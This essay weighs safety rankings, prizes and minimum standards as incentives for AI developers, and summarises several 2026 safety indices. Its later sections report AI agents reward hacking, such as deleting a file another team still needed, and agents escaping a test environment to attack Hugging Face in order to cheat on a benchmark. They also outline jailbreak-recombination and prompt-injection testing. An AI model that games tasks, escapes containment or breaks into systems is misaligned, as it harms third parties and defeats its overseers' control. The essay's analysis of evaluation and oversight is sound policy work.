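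Carmakers have colluded in much this way. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, and better cleaning uses more of it. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance between refills from 2009 to 2014. This restricted competition to clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports that the companies had the technology to do so. The case did not involve a ranking, but it shows that competitors able to exceed a standard can agree not to.

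The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*, Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million through the leniency programme, which rewards companies for revealing cartels. Recycling Magazine's *Commission fines car manufacturers over end-of-life vehicles recycling cartel* reports that Mercedes-Benz also escaped punishment by revealing a cartel over the recycling of old cars. A sponsor of a safety reward could copy this programme by letting the first developer to expose an agreement keep its deposit and receive its partners' deposits.

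Antitrust law can also deter useful agreements. Felstead warns that American courts might treat a joint promise to pause dangerous development as an illegal restriction on output, though a pause required by law would not carry that risk. In the carmakers' case, the European Commission did not object to the companies setting joint minimum quality requirements for parts, because each remained free to demand more. AI developers could likewise set joint minimum safety rules that each is free to exceed. By contrast, competitor clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones, make it easier for all developers to become lax together.

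Adding competitors may not prevent collusion. In a model and laboratory experiment, *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017) found that a larger number of equal-sized firms could make collusion easier. A more direct remedy is to penalise only ties in which both developers cut corners. If each developer in the table had to pay more than 1 in that case, their agreement would bring them less than 3 each. But the sponsor would then have to judge whether both were unsafe in absolute terms, which a ranking doesn't show.

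### Leaders who relax and laggards who give up

Unequal developers have less reason to collude but may also have less reason to compete. Suppose A scores 80 and B scores 50, and judging errors can move either score by up to 5 points. A could let its score fall to 61 and still be certain of first place. B would have to rise above 70 to have any chance, so it may decide that trying isn't worth the effort.

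B might also take a gamble. Suppose steady work would raise its score to 60, while an untested method of controlling its models has a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 90 and otherwise lowers it to 40. The gamble averages only 45, but it is B's only way to win. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that paying only the top places makes risky strategies more attractive than their average results justify. In a safety contest, this encourages the risk-taking that the sponsor wants to prevent.

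Experiments suggest that differences between contestants also affect sabotage. In the envelope experiment, workers undercounted most severely the people who had produced more than they had. When other workers' assessments affected the prize, workers counted a lead of four envelopes as about three. Harbring and Irlenbusch report that in an earlier experiment, the amount of sabotage varied with the mix of favourites and underdogs. If AI developers behave the same way, a clear leader on safety would probably be the main target of its rivals' criticism.

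Rewarding improvement would give every developer something to aim for. If developer A's score rises from 80 to 84 and developer B's from 50 to 60, B wins because it improved more. But a developer that expects such a scheme has a reason to postpone safety work until after the judges have recorded its starting score. Judges can prevent this by using scores from before the scheme was announced, if they have them.

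Another option is leagues, in which developers compete only with others of similar ability. Leagues work well in sport, where there are many teams. With six leading AI developers, three leagues of two would produce close contests, but also the conditions in which spite is strongest.

Spreading the money over more places looks more promising. Harbring and Irlenbusch report that in their earlier experiments, a balanced number of winning and losing prizes seemed to increase productive effort. A sponsor could pay each developer a little more than the one ranked below it, so that most developers have a rival within reach. A leader far ahead of the rest could still relax, but paying it for its margin over the next developer would help prevent that.

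### Grants that pay for capability work

A cash prize can fund the race it was meant to slow. Suppose a developer plans to spend $200 million on safety, then wins a $50 million prize that it may spend only on safety. It can spend the prize as promised, cut its own safety budget to $150 million, and use the $50 million it saves to train a larger model. The developer would have followed the rules but spent no more on safety than it had already planned.

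The sponsor could require total safety spending of $250 million. This closes the gap for a while, but a growing company's budget might have reached that level anyway, and the company could relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. A reward other than money is often better. For example, a sponsor could provide independent testers' time, which is hard to turn into a more capable model. But faster approval directly helps the winner release its models sooner, and prestige attracts customers and staff who may work on anything.

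How much this matters depends on the size of the reward. A $100 million grant would do little to speed up a company worth hundreds of billions, but it would also do little to make it more careful. A $50 billion prize might make the company both faster and more careful. The transfer of R avoids much of the problem, because no money changes hands when both developers stay safe.

An award can also make a dangerous company look respectable. Ministers and customers may hear that a developer is the safest and conclude that it is safe. A sponsor can reduce this risk by publishing an absolute grade next to the rank and withholding the award in years when no developer deserves it.

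Some people would welcome a reward that speeds up the safest developer, because they think that if someone is going to build extremely powerful AI, it should be the most careful company. OpenAI commits to a version of this idea in its charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building AGI first. Felstead notes that the charter doesn't define which projects would qualify. A credible safety ranking could help decide which ones do.

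Rewarding the safer developer reduces risk if rivals don't react too strongly. Suppose developer A's system would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and developer B's a 30 per cent chance, and each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 20 per cent. If a grant raises A's chance of winning to 60 per cent, the overall risk falls to 18 per cent. But if B responds by cutting its safety tests, and its system's chance of causing a disaster rises above 35 per cent, the overall risk will be higher than it was before the grant.

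The evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind is weak, so it is far from certain that low-ranked developers would do so. Speeding up the safest developer makes the most sense when it is much safer than its rivals and shares what it learns. A narrow lead in a ranking is a poor reason to speed a developer up, especially if it got that lead by keeping its methods secret.

### Warning signs and remedies

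| Mechanism | Sign to watch for | Design change |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld research | Developers publish fewer safety methods, or publish them later | Give points for methods that rivals adopt |
| Spite and sabotage | Developers make accusations that judges can't reproduce | Keep rivals off the panel and penalise false claims |
| Collusion | Several developers' scores fall together | Penalise ties at a low level and reward whoever exposes an agreement |
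| Unequal contestants | The leader's score falls but its rank doesn't, or the lowest-ranked stop improving | Pay for improvement, margins and more than one place |
| Grants for capability work | The winner cuts its own safety budget | Pay in testers' time, or require extra safety spending |

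## The case for a minimum standard instead of a ranking, or beneath one

The developer that ranks first for safety may still be dangerous. Anthropic came first of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), but no company scored above C− for its efforts to prevent an existential catastrophe. Supporters of a minimum standard want a rule that every developer must meet, and they worry more about the lowest-ranked developer than the highest-ranked one.

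### Why the least safe developer matters most

Suppose developers A, B and C have a 1, 2 and 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that all three avoid disaster in a given year is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90, or 87.3 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster that year is 12.7 per cent.

| Change | A | B | C | Chance of at least one disaster |
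|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 10% | 12.7% |
| A halves its risk | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 12.2% |
| C halves its risk | 1% | 2% | 5% | 7.8% |
| A standard limits each developer to 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 4.9% |

Halving C's risk reduces the total risk about eleven times as much as halving A's. Even if A became perfectly safe, the total would still be 11.8 per cent. A prize for first place mainly motivates A and B, which contribute very little of that risk.

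The contrast is even sharper for deliberate misuse, because attackers can choose which model to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest models attackers can access. If developer C's model will help anyone build a weapon, better safeguards on developer A's model may not prevent any attacks.

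The argument is about risk, though, and a developer with poor safety practices isn't always the riskiest. If its models are weak, it may be less dangerous than a careful company with the world's most capable model. The argument is also a stronger objection to prizes for first place than to relative rewards in general, since a fine for last place would fall on C. But C is so far behind that it might give up and pay the fine, whereas a regulator enforcing a standard could take C's model off the market.

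A fixed standard also removes a weakness of relative fines. In the two-developer game, a fine on the less safe developer doesn't apply when both are careless, because they tie. Suppose instead that every careless developer pays a fine F. A developer that cuts corners then gets 5 − F against a safe rival and 2 − F against a careless one, while a developer that stays safe gets 3 and 1. If F is above 2, safety is the better choice in both cases, and the developers can't escape the fine by agreeing to be equally lax.

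### Who wants a minimum standard

Some of the strongest supporters of a minimum standard publish rankings themselves. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who blames the race to the bottom on a lack of regulation, told Wendy Lee of the Los Angeles Times (2025) that AI companies "just don't have the incentives to prioritize safety". He told Fortune that even companies with the best intentions have an incentive to release products before their competitors do. He wants binding standards like those for medicine, food and aeroplanes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*.

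Tegmark exaggerated when he called the industry "completely unregulated", because California had passed a law on advanced AI two months earlier. But his institute and FAR.AI clearly don't think rankings are enough. Both signed a September 2026 letter asking the United States Senate for mandatory standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

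FAR.AI has also written its own Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines the attacks that a leading model should be able to withstand. The standard relies entirely on defences that other developers already use, so a developer can't easily object that it is impossible to meet, although FAR.AI says the best safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment. The first version covers common jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) and systematic ways of combining them. Passing doesn't prove that a model is secure, because there are always other attacks. A failure is more informative, since it means that an attacker can break the model with methods that other developers already defend against.

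This standard is absolute, but it comes from comparing developers. When one of them introduces a better defence, FAR.AI can add it to the next version. The developer that went first already complies, while its rivals have to do more work to catch up, which gives companies some reason to lead. But the standard can't require anything that no developer does yet. It also covers misuse, not the danger that developers lose control of their own models. FAR.AI can't enforce the standard, but it suggests that governments could require compliance from companies that sell to them.

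### Self-regulation under supervision

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes a system borrowed from finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, funded by the industry, that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and can overrule it. Brokers can't trade securities unless they join FINRA.

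Thomas wants Congress to require leading AI developers to join a similar body, with the Frontier Model Forum as its starting point. If a new model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, for example, its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to fix the model or hold it back. If it released the model anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the company. No member would lose customers to another that had skipped the tests.

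Small rule changes, such as an updated test, would take effect immediately, though the agency would have a period to suspend them. Larger changes would take months. This speed is probably the plan's main advantage over legislation, which can take years.

An industry that writes its own rules has a reason to make them weak. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Thomas admits that without outside pressure, the industry body's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the law "and then stop". He would let the agency overseeing it demand a rule by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body failed to respond properly. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. He expects developers to support enforcement against each other, because the same rule often costs one company much less than its rival.

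The heads of the leading companies favour different designs. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block releases from the day it starts work, while Demis Hassabis wants a body like FINRA that starts with voluntary reviews and might later control access to the market. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would share their models up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A voluntary review could find serious faults, but it wouldn't stop a race to the bottom, because the developer in the greatest hurry could refuse to take part.

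### What the law requires now

The European Union has stricter rules than California or New York. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic, or very large-scale, risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this requirement currently applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and that the Act is vague about what developers must do to meet it.

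The European Commission has had the power to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that officials prefer to begin with technical discussions, but may inspect models, require safeguards, fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that the maximum fine is €15 million if that is higher.

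A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and most of the developers concerned have signed it. Parts of it depend on comparison. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says signatories will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", so their obligations grow as the best methods improve. It also relaxes some duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer". For example, a developer may skip outside evaluation if it can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But these provisions don't reward a company for beating its rivals, since every developer could qualify at the same time.

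California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish reports on their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

New York's similar law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

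Neither state compares a developer's safety with its rivals', though New York makes developers describe how they incorporate "industry consensus best practices". More importantly, each developer writes its own framework, and New York can fine it for breaking that framework. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This is a fair criticism of the two state laws. The European duty to mitigate risks comes closer, but how close depends on how strictly officials interpret it.

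### The limits of a standard alone

A standard can become too weak without anyone changing it. Suppose a rule requires safeguards that stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. If a new model is ten times as useful to attackers, the one request that gets through may do ten times the harm, yet the developer still complies. Regulators would need to know how much to tighten the rule, but *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreement on how safeguards should strengthen as models become more capable.

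Since developers gain nothing by being safer than a standard requires, A in the three-developer example might respond to a limit of 2 per cent by letting its risk rise from 1 to 2 per cent. The total would then be 5.9 per cent instead of 4.9, still less than half the total without the standard. A lax limit is more worrying, because if it were 5 per cent and all three developers settled there, the total would be 14.3 per cent, which is worse than having no standard.

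A and B could take such risks before the standard existed, so they would need a new reason to become less careful. Legal protection might give them one, because if courts treated compliance as proof that a company had been careful enough, extra safety work would no longer reduce its exposure to lawsuits. ARI says that complying with a federal law shouldn't in itself bring immunity or even a presumption against liability.

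Industry may also weaken a standard before or after it becomes law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how self-regulation of American finance fell short, which led Congress to expand the SEC's powers in 1975. A self-regulatory body for AI might have only a dozen members, and Thomas acknowledges that this would concentrate power. Lawmakers weakened both state laws considerably before they took effect. California cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York also cut its maximum fines to a tenth of their original level. The remaining fines would have little effect on the largest companies, though the cuts don't prove that industry captured the process.

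If winning the race is worth $1 trillion, a $1 million fine offsets an increase of only 0.0001 percentage points in a developer's chance of winning. A European fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion, which offsets 0.09 points. A regulator's power to withdraw a model is much more important, because a company gains far less by finishing a dangerous model early if it can't sell it.

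A standard needs a government able and willing to enforce it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the Commission's planned staff and budget for the AI Office inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In the United States, a December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Congress had still not set a national standard in November 2026, when a technology coalition urged the next Congress to do so (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026).

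The American government has shown that it can stop a release. In June 2026 it restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, then lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. But it had published no standard setting out in advance what developers had to do. Even a clear standard would be hard to apply to foreign models. Thomas would bar cloud companies from offering any that hadn't passed the tests, but he accepts that a determined individual could still get access to them.

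Mistral, the top European developer, came last in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index even though European law already applied to it. Its ranking is weak evidence against binding rules, because the institute stopped collecting information in June, two months before the European Commission could enforce them.

### A standard for the worst and a reward for the best

A government could combine a minimum standard with a ranking. Developers that failed the standard couldn't release their models, and the rest would compete for a reward based on their relative safety. Bornstein and colleagues designed an auction that works this way.

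In the example, a limit of 2 per cent lowers the total risk from 12.7 to 4.9 per cent. If a reward then leads A to halve its own risk, the total falls only to 4.4 per cent. The reward may reduce risk much more by showing the regulator that a stricter standard is practical. If the others can use A's method and the regulator lowers the limit to 0.5 per cent for everyone, the total falls to 1.5 per cent.

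A minimum standard may be easiest to introduce through government purchasing. A government could buy only from developers that met the standard and give preference to the safest of them. Thomas points out that the American executive branch could make compliance a condition of federal contracts while it waited for Congress to act. RAND's options for AI security include a similar programme, in which the government would authorise developers for federal use.

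Rankings and the new state laws could also support each other. New York's lawmakers wanted standardised disclosures because some developers were publishing inconsistent or insufficient information, and these disclosures could help rankers compare companies more fairly. Rankers could give credit for ambitious frameworks, which would partly offset companies' temptation to promise little. They would still miss some of the most important evidence, because companies' summaries of the risks from using their models internally are confidential in both states.

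The standard fails if C can ignore it because, for example, the fine is cheaper than compliance or C uses its most dangerous model only internally. C's risk then stays at 10 per cent, and rewarding A achieves almost nothing. The reward fails if it is too small to influence A, or if customers assume that every model that meets the standard is equally safe. It also loses most of its value if A keeps its method secret, since the regulator can't reasonably require a method that only one company knows.

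The two parts can also undermine each other. If the regulator tightens the standard whenever the leader improves, companies that barely comply have a strong reason to persuade the leader to hold back, much as the German carmakers agreed not to compete on cleaner exhaust. A company with a good rank may also use it to argue that binding rules are unnecessary. If the government adopts the ranking first and then drops its plans for the standard, C still has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year.

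## Whether experts can tell which developer is safer

Rewarding developers for their rank encourages safety only if judges usually rank the safer developer higher. Judges can't check this directly, because nobody knows a developer's true chance of causing a catastrophe. They read companies' documents, attack their models and test how the models behave. Each ranking relies on a different mix of this evidence.

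### How judges rank developers

The best-known ranking, the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, covers nine companies. It uses 37 indicators, such as whistleblower protection and testing by outsiders. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results and a voluntary survey of the companies.

Seven volunteer reviewers then graded each company from A to F in six domains and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj are AI researchers, and Robert Trager and Yi Zeng direct institutes that work on AI governance. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential.

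The table gives the overall scores (A is 4, C is 2 and F is 0) and the grades for two of the domains.

| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | B− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F |
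| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | D− | F |

Reviewers grade against absolute standards, so all nine companies could in principle get an A, but readers still turn the grades into a ranking. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) described Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, who had given it a C+.

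Stein-Perlman's one-man AI Lab Watch, which also scored companies' practices, ended in 2025.

For FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026, researchers split known jailbreaks into parts, wrote software that recombined the parts into new attacks, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons, and estimated what an attacker would spend to find one. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 was enough to find an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every area, and jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

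The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar but harmless ones, because a model that refused every request would be very hard to misuse but would help no one. The index gives more weight to the refusals. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

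In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) cheats to complete its task. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of scenarios and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent.

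The company Arena usually ranks models by blind public votes, but its first safety ranking of agents, published on 3 December, used other AI models as judges. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and ran each five times on 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and the judges decided whether the agent had helped. The results, reported in 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), suggest why votes would have worked badly. In 29.5 per cent of cases, the model took some action before refusing, so a voter who read only the final answer would have thought it safe.

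Gray Swan uses the public in a more promising way. In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people tried to get harmful answers from anonymous models, and each model's score depended on how often they succeeded. The participants didn't have to judge which answer was safer.

### How far the rankings agree

| Ranking | What it measures | Comparison with the Future of Life Institute's order |
|---|---|---|
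| Future of Life Institute | Companies' practices, plans and test results | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI |
| AI Lab Watch | Companies' practices | Ended before the 2026 models came out |
| FAR.AI | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Same order, with Anthropic and OpenAI level |
| Gray Swan, reward hacking | How often agents cheat | Same order, except that OpenAI beats Anthropic |
| Artificial Analysis | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Covers only a small part of what the institute grades |
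| Arena, agent safety | How often agents carry out dangerous requests | Leaves out GPT, Claude and Gemini |

FAR.AI's ranking of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI matches the institute's on five of the six possible pairs and has a tie on the sixth. The reward-hacking results also match on five, if each company is judged by its best reported model. This is encouraging because the methods are so different, and skill at writing policies doesn't help a company withstand an automated attack.

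Judges agree less when they consider different models or dangers. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 per cent of scenarios, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, more than Grok 4.7. Google therefore ranks third of the four companies if judges compare each company's best model, and last if they compare each company's worst. For misuse, the worst model is probably the better guide, since attackers can choose it. For cheating, weighting each model by how much people use it makes more sense. Faisal also reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

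A model's score can also change without any change to the model. In *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), from the security vendor F5 Labs, one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models fell from 91.03 to 73.31 between editions, and two others lost 11 and 15 points. The cause is more likely to be new attacks than changes to all three models at once. All three still scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 65.35, although the Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI far above Alibaba. The two results are compatible, because a model can resist attacks even if its maker has no published plan for catastrophic risks.

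Investors use the word "risk" in yet another sense. The ratings firm Sustainalytics considers Anthropic a high risk on environmental, social and governance grounds (Lupu 2026, in *Sustainalytics*). A sponsor would have to decide which of these qualities to reward before comparing developers.

### What mistakes cost

Ranking accuracy, q, is the probability that judges put the safer developer first. The two-developer game shows how much it matters. Suppose B stays safe and A cuts corners. With probability q, the judges rank B first and A loses R. With probability 1 − q, they make a mistake and A wins R. A's expected loss from the transfer is therefore

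qR − (1 − q)R = (2q − 1)R

Cutting corners against a safe rival gains A 2, so the transfer deters it only if R exceeds 2/(2q − 1).

| Ranking accuracy (q) | R must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 20 |
| 0.5 | No amount is enough |

In the earlier example, where cutting corners was worth $50 billion, the transfer would have to be $100 billion if judges were right 75 per cent of the time and $250 billion if they were right 60 per cent. This assumes that developers care only about the average result, and that two equally safe developers either tie or have the same chance of winning.

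Nobody can measure q for AI safety without knowing the true order. But if two rankings of the same thing disagree about a pair, at least one of them must be wrong, so the amount of disagreement sets an upper limit on q. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two leaderboards for AI systems that make software run faster, and finds that they disagree on 9 of the 28 pairs formed by eight systems. If both leaderboards are meant to measure the same skill, their average accuracy can't be above 84 per cent, and R would have to be at least 2.9. Speeding up software is also much easier to measure than safety.

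The judges' accuracy varies from pair to pair. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Z.ai leads Alibaba by 0.01. If one of the seven reviewers had raised Alibaba's overall score by a third of a grade, its average would have risen by about 0.04, putting it ahead of Z.ai. A single reviewer would have had to raise OpenAI's score by 2.66 points, roughly the difference between a D and an A−, to bring it level with Anthropic. The judges' q is probably close to one half when comparing Z.ai with Alibaba and much higher when comparing Anthropic with Mistral.

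The value of q also depends on which safety measure a developer is considering skipping. Judges might be right 95 per cent of the time about which company is safer overall. But if a company can skip a particular test without the judges noticing, q is one half for that decision, and no prize will persuade the company to run the test.

### Disclosure and safetywashing

Judges find it easier to grade what a company publishes than what it does. Information sharing has 10 of the 37 indicators in the institute's index, more than any other domain, and all three leading companies got their best grade there. For existential safety, which concerns the worst dangers, they each got a D or D+.

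Openness in that domain doesn't explain who came top. Judging by the published letter grades, the first four companies would stay in the same order without that domain, though Alibaba might overtake Z.ai. But withholding information can also lower a company's grades in other domains, because reviewers can't give credit for a safety plan they haven't seen. The institute advises Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full safety framework, which it lists among the ways to raise a score "with relatively modest effort". A company could do so by describing what it already does, and its grade might rise without any change in its conduct.

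Disclosure still deserves some credit, because outsiders can look for mistakes in a published plan and complain when a company breaks it. A sponsor could give a small part of the credit for publishing a plan and the rest for evidence that the company follows it.

Penalising companies for what they reveal is worse. The satirical site Felony Bench counts publicly reported illegal acts by AI agents. In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had the most, with seven or eight each, and Google had none. Some of OpenAI's entries came from its own reports. If a sponsor paid companies for having few reported incidents, one that investigated its agents thoroughly and published the results could lose to one that never looked. For the decision whether to investigate, q would then be below one half, and a larger reward would give developers more reason not to investigate.

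Safetywashing means presenting work as a safety improvement when it instead improves a company's image or its models' general capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found signs of the first kind at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, where leaders' reassuring statements did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that such commitments were an unreliable guide to what the companies do.

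The second kind can happen even when no one intends to mislead. Suppose an honesty test consists of factual questions and treats false answers as dishonest. A model with more knowledge will score better even if it is just as prone to lie, so each larger model will appear safer.

Tests of safeguards seem less prone to this. F5 Labs (2026) found that in July the latest flagship models scored between about 38 and 53 per cent on general performance, while their security scores ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51.1 per cent for performance, near the top of the range, but only 46.58 for security. Artificial Analysis plots its safety scores against general capability, so readers can see whether a model scores higher on safety than others of similar ability.

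### Judges who agree with each other or work for developers

A panel can be much more accurate than its members if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of seven reviewers has a 65 per cent chance of picking the safer of two developers, and the panel follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the panel is right 80 per cent of the time, which halves the required R from 6.7 to 3.3. If all seven share an outlook and always make the same mistakes, the panel is right only 65 per cent of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

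The institute's panel includes people from several countries and disciplines, but several members have strong public views. Krueger calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", and Russell says the race in capabilities has become more extreme. They may well be right, but a panel that worried more about present-day harms might have ranked the companies differently. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C− for present-day harms, while Meta, which finished above them overall, got a D−. Disagreement about how to weight the domains would affect first place less, since Anthropic led in five of the six.

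Keeping individual grades confidential protects reviewers from pressure by companies that might employ or fund them, but it also hides how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute could publish the spread of grades without names, which would show whether a gap like the 0.27 points between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is large compared with the differences between reviewers.

Companies that run tests can have financial ties to the developers they rank. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models have the four lowest cheating rates. Gray Swan is also developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. That tie doesn't seem to have helped Nvidia's score, since prompt-injection attacks on its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded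 in 94.3 per cent of tests when attackers had 15 attempts.

Nvidia and Microsoft, which both build models, helped Artificial Analysis write the list of risks that accompanies its index. They know what business customers worry about, but they also have a reason to prefer risks that their own models handle well.

None of this shows that any of the scores are biased. Gray Swan publishes its results in full, so others can check the calculations. But they can't check the questions, because Gray Swan keeps them private so that developers won't train on them. A sponsor could let an auditor with no ties to the industry inspect private questions and repeat a sample of the tests.

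### Models that judges never see

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in an attempt to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Epoch AI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released carried out the attack, using at least three previously unknown security flaws. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also broken into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

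FAR.AI published its leaderboard at the end of the same month, with GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place. That result can be accurate, because the leaderboard measures whether people can get a model to help them do harm, not what the model does by itself while pursuing a task. The Future of Life Institute's assessment is broader, but its reviewers considered no evidence from after 3 June, so the attack on Hugging Face couldn't affect OpenAI's grade.

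No public test could have covered the unreleased model. Counting only released models could make a ranking less accurate and also weaken the incentive to be safe. A developer could use its most dangerous system internally without lowering its rank, and spend its safety budget on the products that judges test. The institute does consider how companies say they manage internal use, and it told OpenAI to evaluate a model's risks before broad internal use instead of afterwards. But reviewers who rely on a company's description can't tell whether it followed its own procedures.

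A sponsor could require developers to give the judges confidential access to their internal models in order to qualify for the reward. The judges would then need staff able to test the most advanced AI systems.

### Training to the test

A developer can raise its score by preparing its model for the test, without improving what the test is meant to measure. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses this problem in capability tests as a game. Each model has a true quality that the judges can't see. Its developer chooses how much to spend on training for the test, and the developer's reward depends only on the model's rank.

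Suppose A's model scores 80 and B's scores 78 when neither has prepared. B can gain 3 points by spending 1, and first place is worth 5 more than second, so B prepares and takes the lead. A then has a reason to prepare too, and when it regains first place, B's spending is wasted. B does better by stopping, which lets A stop too, but then B has a reason to start again, so no pair of choices is stable.

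Chen and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium of such a game, nobody trains for the test and the ranking is correct. (They consider only equilibria in which developers don't choose at random, and assume that ties never favour the worse model.) Such an equilibrium exists only if no developer could overtake the one above it by spending less than the higher place is worth. A large prize for a narrow win makes this condition harder to meet.

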